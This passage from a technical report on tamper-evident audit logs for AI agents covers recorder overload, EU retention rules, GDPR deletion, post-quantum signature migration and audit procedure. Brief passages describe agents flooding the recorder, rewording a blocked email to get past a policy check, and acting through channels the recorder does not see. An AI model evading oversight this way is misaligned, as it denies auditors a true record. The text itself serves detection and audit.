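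Each processor core has its own key, state and tag, so no core has to wait for another. With 16 threads running, this separation explained 80% of the variation in running time between versions of the system.

Nitro also uses a message authentication code instead of a public-key signature. As a rough comparison, Ali and colleagues reported that checking such a code took 1.4 µs and creating a signature took 23 µs. Nitro uses a lightweight code called Chaskey, which runs inside the Linux kernel without special processor instructions. Shorter entries also help. In one test, Nitro's entries averaged 24 bytes and Auditd's averaged 850.

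Once Nitro has authenticated an entry, it can leave the entry in memory and write to disk later. Each core has a 32 KB buffer, which it empties into a shared 64 MB buffer every 0.2 seconds, and Nitro empties the shared buffer every second. To avoid an overflow, the shared buffer must be at least

S ≥ T × N × s / t,

where N is the number of cores, s the size of each core's buffer, t the time between transfers from the cores and T the time between transfers out of the shared buffer. With Nitro's settings, this is 1 × 36 × 32 KB ÷ 0.2, or about 5.8 MB, so 64 MB leaves plenty of room. The timing of these transfers was the largest factor in preventing losses. It explained 53% of the variation in lost entries with 16 threads and 73% with one.

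Most AI logs don't need all of this. System calls are tiny and can occur hundreds of thousands of times a second, while an AI event may carry a long prompt and usually follows seconds of computation. Message authentication codes also don't suit a log that several parties need to check. A 2% loss is excellent for system calls under stress, but at the hospital it would mean losing 1.7 million events a day.

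Nitro's practice of authenticating entries before buffering them is still worth copying. The Nitro-R variant first removes repeated entries, which cut the number of entries by 88% under stress. An AI recorder shouldn't remove repeats, because two identical tool calls within a second could be separate actions, such as two doses of a drug.

### When the recorder falls behind

A recorder can fall behind because of a surge in events or a slow or full disk. The operator should decide in advance whether to make actions wait, hold records in memory or discard some of them when this happens.

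| Response | Effect on the service | What an auditor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Actions slow down or fail | No gap in the numbering, but longer waits and more timeouts |
| Buffer | Actions continue until the buffer is full | Records saved well after their events, and missing records if the machine crashes |
| Drop | Actions continue | A gap in the numbering, if the recorder numbers events before dropping them |

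Blocking keeps the log complete. In Zhou's tests, the program refused the tool call whenever it couldn't write to its log. *Mandato* plans to test its logging by restarting the gateway and interrupting the service that makes decisions, but has not yet published results. It treats any missing record as "a defect, not a statistic". If the hospital chooses to block, it should turn away new requests before it delays those already in progress, because a delay could stop a service halfway through a prescription.

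Buffering works for short interruptions. The hospital produces 320 KB of evidence records a second, so a 64 MB buffer would hold 200 seconds of records. If the recorder also has to hold payloads averaging 20 KB, the same buffer fills in about three seconds. The payloads therefore need a much larger buffer, or a separate store that is unlikely to fail at the same time.

The recorder also needs spare capacity to catch up after a stall. If 1,000 records arrive every second, a one-minute stall leaves 60,000 waiting. With new records still arriving at that rate, a recorder that can save 3,000 a second clears the backlog in 30 seconds, while one that can save 1,050 needs 20 minutes. Anchors are late until the backlog clears, which lengthens the exposure window. Each record should include the time of the event, and the recorder should log when it saved each group, so that an auditor can tell a backlog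 from records that somebody wrote afterwards. Both times come from the operator's clock, so a late anchor is still a reason for suspicion.

Dropping records is the worst choice for evidence, and the damage depends on when the recorder assigns sequence numbers. Suppose it discards 240 events after event 5,000. If it numbered them before discarding them, the next record is 5,241, and a verifier such as the one in *aiAuthZ* reports a gap. If it numbers only the events it keeps, the next record is 5,001, so the chain verifies and the log looks complete.

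The recorder should therefore number events as they arrive and, once it recovers, write a signed record of how many it dropped, when and why. The auditor then knows how many events are missing but not what they were. The record also doesn't prove the overload was real, since the hospital could invent one to remove an embarrassing approval. The auditor can check whether the number of events before and after the gap was unusually high, and whether the model provider or the pharmacy saw a surge at the same time.

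An intruder or a malfunctioning agent can overload the recorder by flooding it with harmless events until it drops an important one. Limiting each agent's event rate makes this harder. The recorder can also reserve part of its buffer for approvals and prescriptions, and block those actions when that part is full.

An operator can test most of this before going live. The test should send the recorder events of realistic size at twice the expected peak rate, for long enough to exhaust the buffer, and fill the disk partway through. The program that generates the events should keep its own count, because the recorder's count can leave out the events it lost.

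## Keeping the evidence for as long as the law requires

From December 2027, EU law will require operators of high-risk AI systems to keep their logs for at least six months. Kao notes that hospitals, financial institutions and drug companies routinely keep audit logs for ten years or longer. In ten years, the hospital would write 316 billion evidence records, totaling 101 TB, and 6.3 petabytes of payloads. In that time, patients' data will become due for deletion and today's signatures may become forgeable. The operator can handle both problems easily by designing for them at the start, but they are hard to fix afterwards.

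### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act covers logging in Articles 12, 19 and 26. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article specifies log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

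Article 19 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a system's provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the system. A hospital that built its own service could be both provider and deployer. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change it. A patient may sue years after a wrong dose, so six months is too short for a hospital that wants to defend itself.

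The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The hospital's service recommends doses, so it probably counts as a medical device. A system already in use by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

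The three articles require only logging and retention, not tamper evidence. As worded, Article 12 would allow the hospital to keep its log in a text file that it can edit. The Act relies on penalties instead. For systems that the EU's AI Office supervises, the 2026 regulation allows fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 12 and 26, which may cover how to protect logs.

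Two technical standards on AI logging are in preparation. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, sets out requirements and an information model for logging events. *prEN 18229-1*, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, offers terminology, requirements and guidance. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was at the earlier stage of public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC lists a publication date of 30 May 2027 for its own standard, and its *Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives 14 June 2027 for the European edition of the international one. The published summaries of both standards describe logging but do not mention tamper evidence.

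The US Food and Drug Administration's rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, comes closer. It applies to records that the agency's other rules require, so it would cover the hospital's service in a drug trial but not in ordinary care. Systems must let people identify invalid or altered records, and must keep secure, time-stamped audit trails in which a change does not obscure the earlier entry. The organization must keep each trail at least as long as the record it concerns. The rule in effect requires tamper evidence but prescribes no method, so a company can try to comply with access controls and a database's own audit trail, which an administrator may still be able to rewrite.

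The only explicit requirement comes from an IETF draft on authorizing agents, which has no legal force. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* quotes the draft's rule that audit records "MUST be tamper-evident". An operator that builds a hash-chained, anchored log today therefore does so mostly for its own disputes and its customers, not because a regulator requires it.

### When a hash is still personal data

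The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires organizations to delete personal data once they no longer need it and gives people a right to have their data erased. That right has exceptions for legal duties and legal claims, so the hospital can usually refuse to delete a log while a retention law applies. A conflict arises when the reason for keeping the data has expired but the hashes are still part of a chain whose tip other people hold.

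Deleting the payload may not be enough, because the remaining hash may still be personal data. In a 2014 opinion on anonymization, the EU's data protection authorities classed hashing as pseudonymization, which makes data harder to connect to a person but leaves it personal. Their reason was that an attacker can guess inputs and check them against the hash. Salts are meant to prevent this, but the authorities warned that a salted hash may also be reversible with reasonable effort. They considered a keyed hash much safer once its key is deleted, because an attacker would then have to try every possible key. The European Data Protection Board's 2025 draft guidelines on blockchains also generally treat hashes of personal data as personal data.

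The same hash can be personal data for one holder but not for another. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymized data is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the person. A time-stamping company that holds a Merkle root over 10,000 salted records very likely has no such means, but the hospital does as long as it still has the payloads or the salts.

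The hospital can therefore delete an event by destroying its payload and its secret salts. The 320-byte evidence record stays, every link still verifies, and the root still matches the anchor. If each salt had 128 random bits, nobody can test a guess about the patient against the remaining hashes. Any copies of the payload and salts in backups, or held by a second writer, the model provider or an earlier auditor, must also be destroyed.

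Deletion of this kind is more certain to work technically than to satisfy the law. Bindschaedler and colleagues offer it as a mechanism and do not claim that it is legally sufficient. They say that depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and how easily someone could link the remaining metadata to a person. Their caution is reasonable, because if the record still shows that the service applied its policy for a rare disease at 14:05:09, the hospital's appointment book may be enough to identify the patient.

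A strict authority might want the evidence record itself deleted. A Merkle tree allows this, because the hospital can keep only the record's 32-byte hash and still compute the root. The hash chain does not, since each link hashes the full record. A designer can avoid the problem by hashing the record before chaining it:

ℓⱼ = H(ℓⱼ₋₁ ‖ j ‖ H(rⱼ)).

The hospital can then delete rⱼ, keep H(rⱼ), and still show that the chain is unbroken.

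A dishonest operator could use privacy as an excuse to delete an embarrassing event, so the recorder should log each deletion as a separate event. The entry should give the affected sequence numbers, the date, the legal ground and the person who approved the deletion, but not the patient's name. Anchoring these entries helps an auditor distinguish a deletion made two days after a complaint from one that followed a published schedule.

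### Keys that open one event at a time

The Agent Flight Recorder encrypts payloads with a hierarchy of keys, which is meant to let an operator disclose some events without exposing the rest. The operator holds one master secret. From it, the recorder derives a key for each epoch t, and from the epoch key a separate key for each event i:

Kₜ = HKDF(master, epoch IDₜ)

kₜ,ᵢ = HKDF(Kₜ, event IDᵢ).

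HKDF is a standard key-derivation function built from a keyed hash. It works in one direction, so someone with an event key cannot compute the epoch key above it or the keys of neighboring events.

If an auditor wants to see three prescriptions from one of the hospital's 10-second epochs, which contains 10,000 events, the hospital hands over the keys for those three events. The auditor decrypts their payloads and checks them against the evidence records, while the other 9,997 payloads stay unreadable.

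This works only while the hospital can choose which keys to release. If a court orders it to hand over the epoch key, the recipient can derive all 10,000 event keys. At four events per request, that exposes about 2,500 requests, nearly all from patients who have nothing to do with the case. Handing over the master secret would expose the entire log. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore promise selective disclosure for cooperative audits but not for compelled ones. As a future remedy, they suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

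The hierarchy also makes deletion harder. If the hospital destroys one event key, it can derive the same key again from the epoch key and the event ID. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that the operator has to destroy the epoch key or re-encrypt the keys beneath it. But anyone with the master secret can recompute the epoch key, so destroying the epoch key is not enough while that secret exists.

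To delete a single event for good, the hospital would have to take these steps:

1. Derive the other 9,999 event keys of that epoch and save them separately, which takes about 320 KB.
2. Derive and save the epoch keys of all other epochs, at 276 KB for each day of the log.
3. Destroy the event key, the epoch key and the master secret, including every backup.

Little data is involved, but replacing the master secret of a live medical log to meet one patient's request is risky because a mistake would make other patients' records unreadable.

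Destroying the key also leaves the hash of the unencrypted payload in the evidence record. If the payload contains no random value, this is the kind of hash that the European authorities regard as personal data.

An operator that expects deletions should organize its keys by patient instead of by epoch. The hospital could generate a random key for each patient and month, and derive from it both the encryption keys and the salts for that patient's events. Destroying that key would make the patient's payloads for the month unreadable and prevent anyone from testing guesses against the remaining hashes. When a retention period ends, the hospital would destroy all the keys for that month. It could still disclose individual events, and a court order for one of these keys would expose one patient's events for one month rather than 10,000 events from unrelated patients. No outsider can confirm that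 the hospital kept no copy of a key it claims to have destroyed, but this is true of any deletion.

### What a quantum computer would break

Ed25519, ECDSA and RSA signatures depend on mathematical problems that a sufficiently large quantum computer could solve. Anyone with such a computer could compute the hospital's private key from its public key and sign anything as the hospital. A 2024 draft from NIST proposed disallowing these signatures after 2035. A record that the hospital signs in 2028 and keeps for ten years would be kept until 2038, after that date.

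Kao calls the threat to logs "harvest now, forge later". An attacker copies the records today, waits until the signature scheme is broken, then produces altered versions with valid signatures. Once the scheme is broken, the hospital could also benefit by disowning a genuine record, arguing that anyone could have signed it.

Hash functions would hold up much better against quantum computers. The best general quantum method for finding an input with a given SHA-256 hash takes around 2¹²⁸ steps. A quantum search for collisions would in theory take about 2⁸⁵ steps, but it needs an implausibly large quantum memory.

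Kao proves quantum versions of the three security properties. The proofs treat the hash function as a random function that the attacker can evaluate on many inputs at once, in quantum superposition, because the function is public and can be run on the attacker's own machine. The attacker can send the recorder only ordinary requests, not superpositions of them. The bounds for binding and for the hash chain contain only the chance of finding a hash collision, while the integrity bound also includes the chance of forging a signature. Binding and the hash chain property would therefore still hold if Ed25519 were broken, apart from the gap at the chain's all-zero start.

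The integrity theorem counts a second valid signature on an old record as a forgery, so it needs a stronger assumption than the one Kao states. That assumption is strong unforgeability, which also rules out new signatures on old messages. NIST designed ML-DSA, one of its post-quantum signature schemes, to have this property, so for ML-DSA only the stated assumption needs correcting. For a scheme without this property, the security game can be changed so that the attacker wins only by producing a record for a new event.

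### How large the records become

NIST published two suitable schemes as standards in August 2024. ML-DSA relies on certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, being hard to solve. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, which a hash-chained log already depends on. The table uses Kao's eight-field layout and approximate speeds for one processor core, and its last two columns apply these to the hospital's 1,000 events a second.

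| Scheme | Signature | Whole record | Signatures per second | Hospital's records per day | Cores needed to sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 64 bytes | 320 bytes | 35,000 | 27.6 GB | 0.03 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 bytes | 3.6 KB | 5,000 | 308 GB | 0.2 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 bytes | 4.9 KB | 3,000 | 422 GB | 0.33 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 bytes | 8.1 KB | 5 | 701 GB | 200 |

The records are still all the same size, but the signature now takes up more than 90% of each one. Kao's record layout reserves at most 256 bytes for "Ed25519 or PQ signature", which is too few for a signature from any of the three post-quantum schemes. A designer should store signatures beside the 256 bytes of hashes, with a label for the scheme, so that changing the scheme later does not change the record format.

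The hospital could sign each record with ML-DSA-65, which would add about 280 GB a day to 1.7 TB of payloads. SLH-DSA is impractical for single records because signing alone would occupy 200 cores, but it works well for epoch roots. The hospital closes an epoch every ten seconds, and one SLH-DSA signature takes a fifth of a second. A day's 8,640 signatures take up 68 MB.

For now, signing each record with Ed25519 and each epoch root with SLH-DSA seems best. Nobody can yet break Ed25519 in the ten seconds before the root is signed, and after that the root's hash-based signature covers the record. If a quantum computer that could break Ed25519 seemed close, the hospital would need to add an ML-DSA signature to every record.

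### Three ways to migrate a log

Kao describes three ways to add post-quantum protection to an existing log. The table shows them applied with ML-DSA-65 to 100 million records, which the hospital writes in little more than a day.

| Method | Which records | New signatures | Added storage | What an auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid signatures | New ones only | 100 million | 331 GB | The recorder, as before |
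| Re-signing each record | Old ones | 100 million | 331 GB | That the records were genuine when the service signed them |
| Signing Merkle roots of batches of 65,536 | Old ones | 1,526 | 5 MB | The same |

With hybrid signatures, the recorder signs each new record with both the old scheme and a post-quantum one, so a forger has to break both. This also protects against a mathematical attack on ML-DSA, which is much younger than the schemes it replaces. The verifier has to require both signatures. Otherwise, an attacker who has broken Ed25519 could leave out the post-quantum signature and pass off a forgery as a record from before the change. The hospital can prevent this by logging and anchoring the sequence number at which hybrid signing began.

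A service inside a hardware security module or TEE can hash each old record and sign the hash with a post-quantum key. Kao estimates that one core, at 5,000 signatures a second, can sign ten million records in 34 minutes, so 100 million would take about five and a half hours. Kao's procedure includes no checks before signing. The service should first verify the old signature, the chain and the anchors, because a new signature on an altered record would make the alteration look more credible.

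Signing batches takes far less time and storage. The operator builds a Merkle tree over each batch of old records and signs only the root. In Kao's example, batches of 4,096 records give 24,415 roots, which take under five seconds to sign. With batches of 65,536, there are 1,526 roots, and the signatures take up 5 MB instead of 331 GB. To prove that an old record belongs to such a batch, the operator supplies 16 hashes, or 512 bytes, along with the signed root. It can recompute these hashes on request instead of storing them. Most of the work is reading and hashing 32 GB of records.

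Batching makes even SLH-DSA practical for old records. On one core, signing 1,526 roots would take about five minutes, while signing 100 million records individually would take 231 days.

Whether the operator signs records in batches or singly, the auditor mainly has to trust that nobody altered them before they were signed. Kao lists "trusted tree construction" as the assumption behind batching and a "trusted re-signing process" as the one behind signing records singly, but a badly built tree is easy to detect because anyone with the records can rebuild it and check its root.

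An operator that already keeps Merkle trees can skip most of this work. In ten years, the hospital would accumulate 31.6 million epoch trees. It could build one more tree over their roots and sign its root with a single post-quantum signature. A proof for any record from those ten years would then contain 14 hashes within its epoch and 25 above it, or 1,248 bytes.

### Why migration has to come before the break

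Suppose the hospital records a 5 mg dose in 2028, and in 2040 a forger computes the hospital's old Ed25519 private key and uses it to sign a fake 2028 record for 50 mg. If the hospital had signed and published its batch roots in 2035, an auditor would find only the genuine record under them. If the hospital waits until 2041, its re-signing service will have two records with valid signatures and no way to tell from the signatures which is older, and signing both would give the fake the same protection as the original.

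A post-quantum signature does not prove when it was made either. In 2041, the hospital could sign a rewritten history with its new key and claim to have done so in 2035. It therefore has to anchor the new roots with an outside party when it migrates.

Old anchors can still protect an operator that migrates too late. If the regulator has kept the hospital's 2028 roots in its own archive, the hospital can rebuild the trees from its stored records and show that they lead to those roots. The forger's 50 mg record doesn't, and making it lead there would require breaking the hash function. Records that were never anchored, or whose anchors have since been lost, don't have this protection.

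Some anchors also weaken over time. A timestamp service signs its tokens, usually with RSA or ECDSA, so a forger who breaks the service's key can issue tokens with any date. The remedy is to timestamp the old token and the data it covers again under a newer scheme while the old one is still secure. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta proposed this in the early 1990s. Reports from TEEs need renewing in the same way, because Intel and AMD processors sign them with ECDSA. A public blockchain also depends on signatures, but many independent computers hold copies of its old entries, and a forger would have to discredit those copies too.

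Replacing the hash function would be harder than replacing the signature. Kao's migration methods apply a new hash to the evidence record, which contains only the old SHA-256 hashes of the payloads. If someone learned to find a second input for an existing SHA-256 hash, they could substitute a different prompt or reply, and the new signature would still verify. The operator would have to rehash the payloads with the new function before such an attack became possible, and it can do so only for payloads it has not yet deleted.

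## Carrying out an audit with the evidence

Suppose a patient complains that the hospital's service sent a prescription without a doctor's approval. The hospital replies that a doctor approves every prescription, and hands over its signed, chained and anchored log for March. An auditor could verify all 2.7 billion records in about three hours and still not know whether the reply is true, because valid signatures don't show that doctors approved anything. The auditor should therefore work in this order:

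1. Agree with the operator on the exact claim and on how the evidence will decide it.
2. Obtain public keys, anchors and policy versions from outside the operator.
3. Check the signatures, chain, epochs and inclusion proofs.
4. Request payloads for a sample of events and recompute their hashes.
5. Compare the log with a record that the operator didn't write.
6. Report which claims the evidence supports, contradicts or leaves open.

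### Turning a statement into a claim

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* considers a claim auditable only if it specifies a policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the required records and who writes them, and a decision rule. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these, so it cannot be audited, whatever the logs contain. The auditor must also be able to obtain the required records. The paper adapts this test from professional assurance, where practitioners check whether suitable criteria and evidence exist before they accept an engagement.

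Its worked example is invented. A firm has an agent that summarizes documents and emails them, and it states that "a person approves every external email". The paper rewrites the statement like this:

| Element | The firm's claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: before the agent emails an attachment outside the firm, a signed-in person must approve a grant (a recorded permission) for that recipient and attachment |
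| Actions and period | The agent's external emails with attachments, 1–31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | The agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries |
| Decision rule | One of the three verdicts below |

The verdict is "contradicted" if the records show that an authentic email within the claim's scope violated P-7. If the violation is a missing grant, proving it requires a complete grant log for the relevant period. The verdict is "supported" if the evidence shows that the records captured every such email and that each one complied. Otherwise the verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record.

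The rewritten claim is narrower than the firm's statement. It leaves out emails without attachments, and under it one approval can cover several documents for the same recipient. The auditor should report the narrower claim alongside the verdict, since a customer could easily assume that the verdict covers the firm's original statement.

Fixing the claim first also prevents the firm from choosing a convenient definition after an unapproved email is found. An operator can anchor its claims before the events happen. In a test of AI agents, *ClaimReceipt* (2026) obtained outside timestamps for the test plan five milliseconds before issuing the first of 30 preassigned tickets.

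Before verifying any signatures, the auditor should check that the records contain the fields the decision rule needs. *Auditable Agents* proves that if every relevant record lacks a required field, the policy is undecidable however many events the system logs. If the hospital's approval records contain the doctor's name but not the dose, the auditor cannot tell from them whether the doctor approved 5 mg or 50 mg.

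### Verifying the records

If the hospital supplies both the log and the public key, it could have created both shortly before the audit. The auditor should get the keys from the party that registered them, and the anchors from the time-stamping company, the regulator or the blockchain. The auditor also needs the hospital's list of chains, its anchoring schedule and any attestation reports, each from someone who received it at the time. The hospital can supply the text of its dosing rules, because the auditor can hash the text and compare the hash with the policy field in anchored records.

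With the full log, the auditor then takes four steps:

1. Check each record's signature with the key in force at that point, following the signed handovers from one key to the next.
2. Recompute every link and look for gaps or repeats in the sequence numbers.
3. Rebuild each epoch's Merkle tree and compare its root and record count with the anchor.
4. Check that each epoch root includes the previous one and that the anchors arrived on schedule.

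An auditor with only a few records can check their inclusion proofs instead. Bindschaedler and colleagues' verifier returns "verified", "tampered" or "incomplete". The "incomplete" result is useful because it separates missing material from material that doesn't match.

AWS's logging service, CloudTrail, has a similar checking tool. According to AWS, the tool starts with the newest digest file, which contains the hashes of a group of log files. It checks the digest's location and signature, then the log files, and then moves to the previous digest. If a digest is missing or invalid, the tool prints the period it couldn't check.

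The tool's summary can still mislead a hasty reader. In one of AWS's examples, 22 of 23 digests and 63 of 63 log files are valid. The second figure seems to cover every log file, but the tool can't validate files listed only in the invalid digest. It also ignores log files that no digest lists, so it wouldn't report a file someone had added to the folder.

AWS's tool doesn't work on log files downloaded to a local disk, so an outside auditor with a copy needs a separate verifier. AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation* explains how to write one.

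A verifier that reports no problems may be unable to detect them. To rule this out, Shaw ran the checking program on a deliberately weakened system, the one whose database lost seven decisions, and confirmed that the program reported the losses. An auditor can test a verifier the same way by deleting a record, cutting off the end and changing a payload in a copy of the hospital's log.

### Interpreting a failed check

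A failed check shows that something doesn't match, but it doesn't show why. Most failures have innocent explanations that the auditor can test.

| What the auditor sees | Innocent causes | Suspicious causes | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad signature | Wrong public key; damaged file | Someone changed the record or signed it with another key | Key handovers; a second copy of the record |
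| Broken link | Crash during a write; recorder restored from an old backup | Someone edited, removed or reordered records | Restart records; the last anchor before the break |
| Missing epoch | Lost or moved files | The operator removed the epoch | The anchors on either side; copies held elsewhere |
| Late anchor | Service outage; backlog in the recorder | The operator delayed the anchor to rewrite records | Other customers' anchors; failed attempts in the log |
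| Missing payload | Scheduled deletion; storage failure | The operator deleted embarrassing content | Deletion entries; the model provider's copies |
| Payload doesn't match its hash | Different encoding rules; a rounded number | Someone changed the payload | The version of the encoding rules; published test examples |
| Unknown code measurement | New software release | The operator patched the recorder | The release list; an independent build of the code |
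| Outside event with no matching record | Shared account; missing identifier; an event near midnight on the last day | The agent bypassed the recorder, or the operator left the event out | Which program or person sent the request |

AWS's tool prints "INVALID" even for a digest that someone has only moved to another folder.

A hardware error can also damage a log permanently. In June 2021, Google's monitoring found a fault in Yeti2022, a public log of website certificates run by DigiCert. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, traced it to a single flipped bit in one stored hash, at about the 65.6 millionth entry. DigiCert couldn't repair the log without finding an input that produced the corrupted hash. Chrome retired the log, even though the most likely cause was a random hardware error.

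An auditor can often recognize damage from a single flipped bit. If the bit is in a stored hash, the stored and recomputed hashes differ in one of their 256 bits, whereas after an edit to the record they differ in about 128. If the bit is in the record, the auditor can flip each of the 2,048 bits in its eight hashes in turn and check whether the link then verifies. A one-bit change in a payload is harder to dismiss as an accident, since changing "5 mg" to "4 mg" in ordinary text also flips just one bit.

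Ayer, who has monitored certificate logs for nine years, distinguishes failures that a log can recover from, such as returning the wrong entries, from permanent failures, such as signing a root inconsistent with earlier roots. The auditor can apply this distinction by asking the hospital for another copy. If the second copy matches the anchor, the first was faulty and the evidence is intact. If the hospital has signed two conflicting roots, no new copy can reconcile them.

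The cause of a failure may also take time to find. In *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*, Valenta (2025) withdrew the company's request for browsers to accept a group of certificate logs after parts of one log went missing, before anyone knew why. An auditor can likewise report a failure and its extent before the cause is known.

### Sampling the payloads

So far, the auditor has checked the records without learning what happened in any event. To complete Kao's verification procedure, the auditor also needs the payloads and their salts from the hospital.

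Checking every payload would mean reading 1.7 TB for each day of the log, so the auditor takes a random sample. If a fraction p of the payloads is missing or altered, a sample of n contains at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of payloads are bad, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. But if the hospital altered one payload out of a day's 86.4 million, the same sample has about one chance in 288,000 of including it. The auditor should therefore also request every event connected to the complaint and a larger share of high-risk events, such as prescriptions for controlled drugs. The hospital should not learn which payloads the auditor wants until it has handed over the records.

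For each sampled event, the auditor should also request the events around it. *Auditable Agents* describes an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, changes the text and then gets approval. An auditor who sees only the approved attempt can't tell whether the agent sent an ordinary email or found a way around the policy.

### Searching for a particular event

After an incident, an investigator usually wants to find specific events rather than estimate an error rate. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared text searches with searches of structured fields on several such questions besides the one about the safety check. The table gives the precision of each search, which is the share of returned results that are correct.

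| Question | Text search | Structured search |
|---|---|---|
| Which safety check evaluated the destructive command? | 0.013 (1 of 79) | 1.0 |
| Did another agent delegate the command? | 0.077 (1 of 13) | 1.0 |
| Which event read the test system's configuration? | 0.5 (1 of 2) | 1.0 |
| Which chain of events led to the command? | 0 | 1.0 |

These figures exaggerate the benefit of structured fields. The researchers planted the failures and wrote the queries themselves, and they ran each test only once. They acknowledge that they compared their system with plain logs rather than a mature audit product, and that they didn't ask independent investigators to work on real incidents. Their text search for the safety check also used general words such as "guardrail", while the structured search used the name of the specific rule. A text search for that name might have done much better if the plain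 log contained it.

The results for delegation and causal-chain questions are more convincing, because the investigator has to follow references from one event to another to answer them. A structured record can contain the identifier of the event that led to it, while a text search only finds events that contain the same words.

None of these searches works on a log that contains only hashes. Suppose an investigator wants every prescription above 10 mg. The hashes of "9 mg", "10 mg" and "11 mg" have no recognizable order, so he can't select the larger doses. He can test exact guesses against unsalted fields, but not against salted ones.

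The investigator therefore has to search the payloads and then check each result against its evidence record. This check detects altered results but not missing ones, so he should either run the search himself on the hospital's system or check a random sample of the excluded events for any that belong in the results.

### Comparing the log with an outside record

Auditors of company accounts check whether recorded events happened and whether every event was recorded. An auditor of an AI log can check both by comparing the log with an independent record in both directions. At the hospital, the auditor looks up each logged prescription in an outside pharmacy's records, then looks up each of the pharmacy's prescriptions in the log. In tests by Dai and colleagues, such a comparison found 64 of 66 alterations.

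The comparison works best if both records use the same identifier for each action. Matching by time is less reliable because clocks differ and answers can arrive late. Even with identifiers, one action can leave two records. This happened with 65 calls in Shaw's tests. The client gave up waiting, ran the call and logged it as unchecked, but the service still went on to record a decision. An auditor who adds up checked and unchecked calls would count each of these calls twice.

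In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt for it. These receipts are good evidence of individual actions, but a set of valid receipts can be incomplete. A dishonest log operator can leave some out of its answer, or the auditor may search one log when other receipts are in another. The paper suggests sending every receipt to several independent logs and searching all of them. The auditor should also ask the pharmacy directly for its full list of prescriptions, instead of relying on the receipts the hospital chose to present.

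In the invented email case, the auditor first receives only the agent's configuration. It allows emails to any address and includes an approval step, but it can't show which emails the agent sent in March. The claim is therefore undecidable. The auditor then obtains the logs and examines four emails:

| Email | Agent's log | Independent records | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Refers to grant g-5531 | A person approved that grant for the same recipient and attachment three seconds before sending, and the gateway delivered the email | Complied with P-7 |
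| tx-23 | Contains a confirmation from the agent's chat window, but no grant | The gateway delivered the email, and the complete grant log has no grant for it | Violated P-7 |
| tx-31 | Contains no grant and no identifier for matching it with other records | The firm lost that hour's grant log when it moved its storage | Undecidable |
| Fourth email | No entry | The gateway shows an email with an attachment from the agent's account, and the server has no matching grant | Undecidable |

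Email tx-23 alone is enough to contradict the claim. The user may well have clicked "confirm", but the agent's own interface recorded the click, and P-7 requires a grant from the authorization server. The finding doesn't show what the user intended or who is legally responsible. Email tx-31 can't be decided either way because the missing grant may have been in the lost log.

A log can pass verification and still be incomplete. The agent's signed, hash-chained log verifies, but it contains three emails while the gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, or the log may have lost its entry. The firm could also have rebuilt the chain without the entry, because nobody outside the firm held a checkpoint. An anchor could have ruled out a later deletion, but it could not have revealed an email that the agent never logged.

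The auditor can't call the fourth email a violation either, because a person might have sent it from the same account. If the gateway had recorded that the agent sent the email, and the grant log was complete, the missing grant would have been a second violation.

### Why the operator's own log can't support "every"

Suppose the agent sent two emails in March, both with grants. In a different history, it also sent a third email without a grant and never logged it. The log is identical in both histories, so its signatures, chain tip and anchors are identical too.

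An auditor who has only this log must reach the same verdict for both histories. Only "undecidable" avoids an error in both, because "supported" would be wrong in the second and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves this in general. If a violation could always have occurred without changing any independent record the auditor reads, no rule that avoids false verdicts can return "supported". Anchoring every second instead of every hour doesn't help, because the anchors cover the same entries. The hospital could therefore provide 2.7 billion valid signatures for March and still not establish that a doctor approved every prescription.

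The proof is correct, but its importance depends on four assumptions.

**The operator can omit an action from the log without a trace.** *HANSARD* (2026) proposes that witnesses outside the agents number the events on each channel, such as tool calls or messages between agents, so that a missing event leaves a gap in the numbering. This is consistent with the proof, because a witness that the operator can't control provides an independent record. *HANSARD* must also assume that agents act only through channels that have a witness.

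Knowing the number of events in advance can serve the same purpose. When *ClaimReceipt* removed the last of its 30 receipts, the remaining 29 still formed a valid chain, but the system reported inconclusive coverage. This method suits a planned test better than a hospital, which can't know in advance how many prescriptions its doctors will write. The parts of *ClaimReceipt*'s test system had separate keys but did not belong to separate organizations, so the test did not show that the method works against a dishonest operator.

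In practice, auditors accept some risk of being wrong. The hospital's auditor could secretly send 300 requests for fictitious patients and check that all of them reach the log. A recorder that loses 1% of requests at random would have only about a 5% chance of passing. Passing would be evidence against accidental losses, such as SWE-agent's missing calls, but a hospital that removes only embarrassing events would pass every time.

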